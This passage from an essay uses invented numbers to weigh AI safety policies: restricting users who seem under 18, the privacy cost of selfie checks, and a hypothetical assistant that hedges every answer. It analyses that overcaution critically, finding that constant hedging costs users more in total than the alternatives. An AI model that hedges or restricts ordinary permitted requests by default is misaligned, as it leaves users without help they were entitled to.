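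We can use invented numbers to show how such a system would score on the three measures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18. The unrestricted version does 40 points of harm to each minor, and the restricted version does 2 points of harm to each adult. The system recognizes 90 of the minors and wrongly restricts 45 adults.

| Policy | Total loss | Worst loss | Losses above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
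| Restrict nobody | 4,000 | 40 | 100 |
| Restrict those who seem under 18 | 490 | 40 | 10 |
| Restrict everybody | 1,800 | 2 | 0 |

Estimating age gives by far the lowest total harm, but it leaves ten minors as badly off as before. Restricting everybody is the only option that protects them, but it would also restrict 900 adults. When the system is very unsure about someone's age, total harm is lowest if it restricts that person whenever the chance that they are under 18 is above 2/42, or about 5%. On these numbers, OpenAI is right to restrict people in cases of doubt, even though most of the people restricted for that reason would be adults.

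New users probably bear most of the burden, because the system has little information about a new account. The selfie also reduces privacy, especially for adults who use ChatGPT for things they wouldn't want linked to their face. When OpenAI announced its plans in September 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that asking for identification compromises adults' privacy, but he thought the tradeoff was worthwhile. That seems reasonable where a child could come to serious harm, but less so for restrictions that merely avoid awkward subjects.

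### What permanent caution costs

A fourth assistant, D, never stops being cautious. It hedges every answer a little, so its user loses 1 point on each of 100 requests. Its worst loss is 1 and it never breaks the limit of 10, so it beats A, B and C on both measures. But its total loss is 100, more than twice B's, which is the next highest. If the default is 10 points short of the best result, D does no harm, and its user's entire loss is missed benefit.

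Even someone who puts the worst-off first need not choose D, because D's user loses 100 points over the whole period and C's user loses only 40. D is the better choice only if losing 40 points at once is so grave that no number of small losses can outweigh it, even when the same person bears them all. Many people would accept that about a dangerous rise in potassium but not about a bad restaurant, and D hedges about restaurants too.

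If D hedged only during the cold start, the first 20 requests, and then answered as well as A, B and C do, its total loss would be 20, lower than A's 30, and it would beat all three on every measure. D would have to learn about the user during those requests, and it would learn little from cautious answers. But it could ask her ten questions, losing 0.5 points for each, and still lose only 25 in total. The questions would fail for a woman who doesn't know that she has kidney disease, because none of her ten replies would reveal it, and D might recommend the salt on the 21st request.
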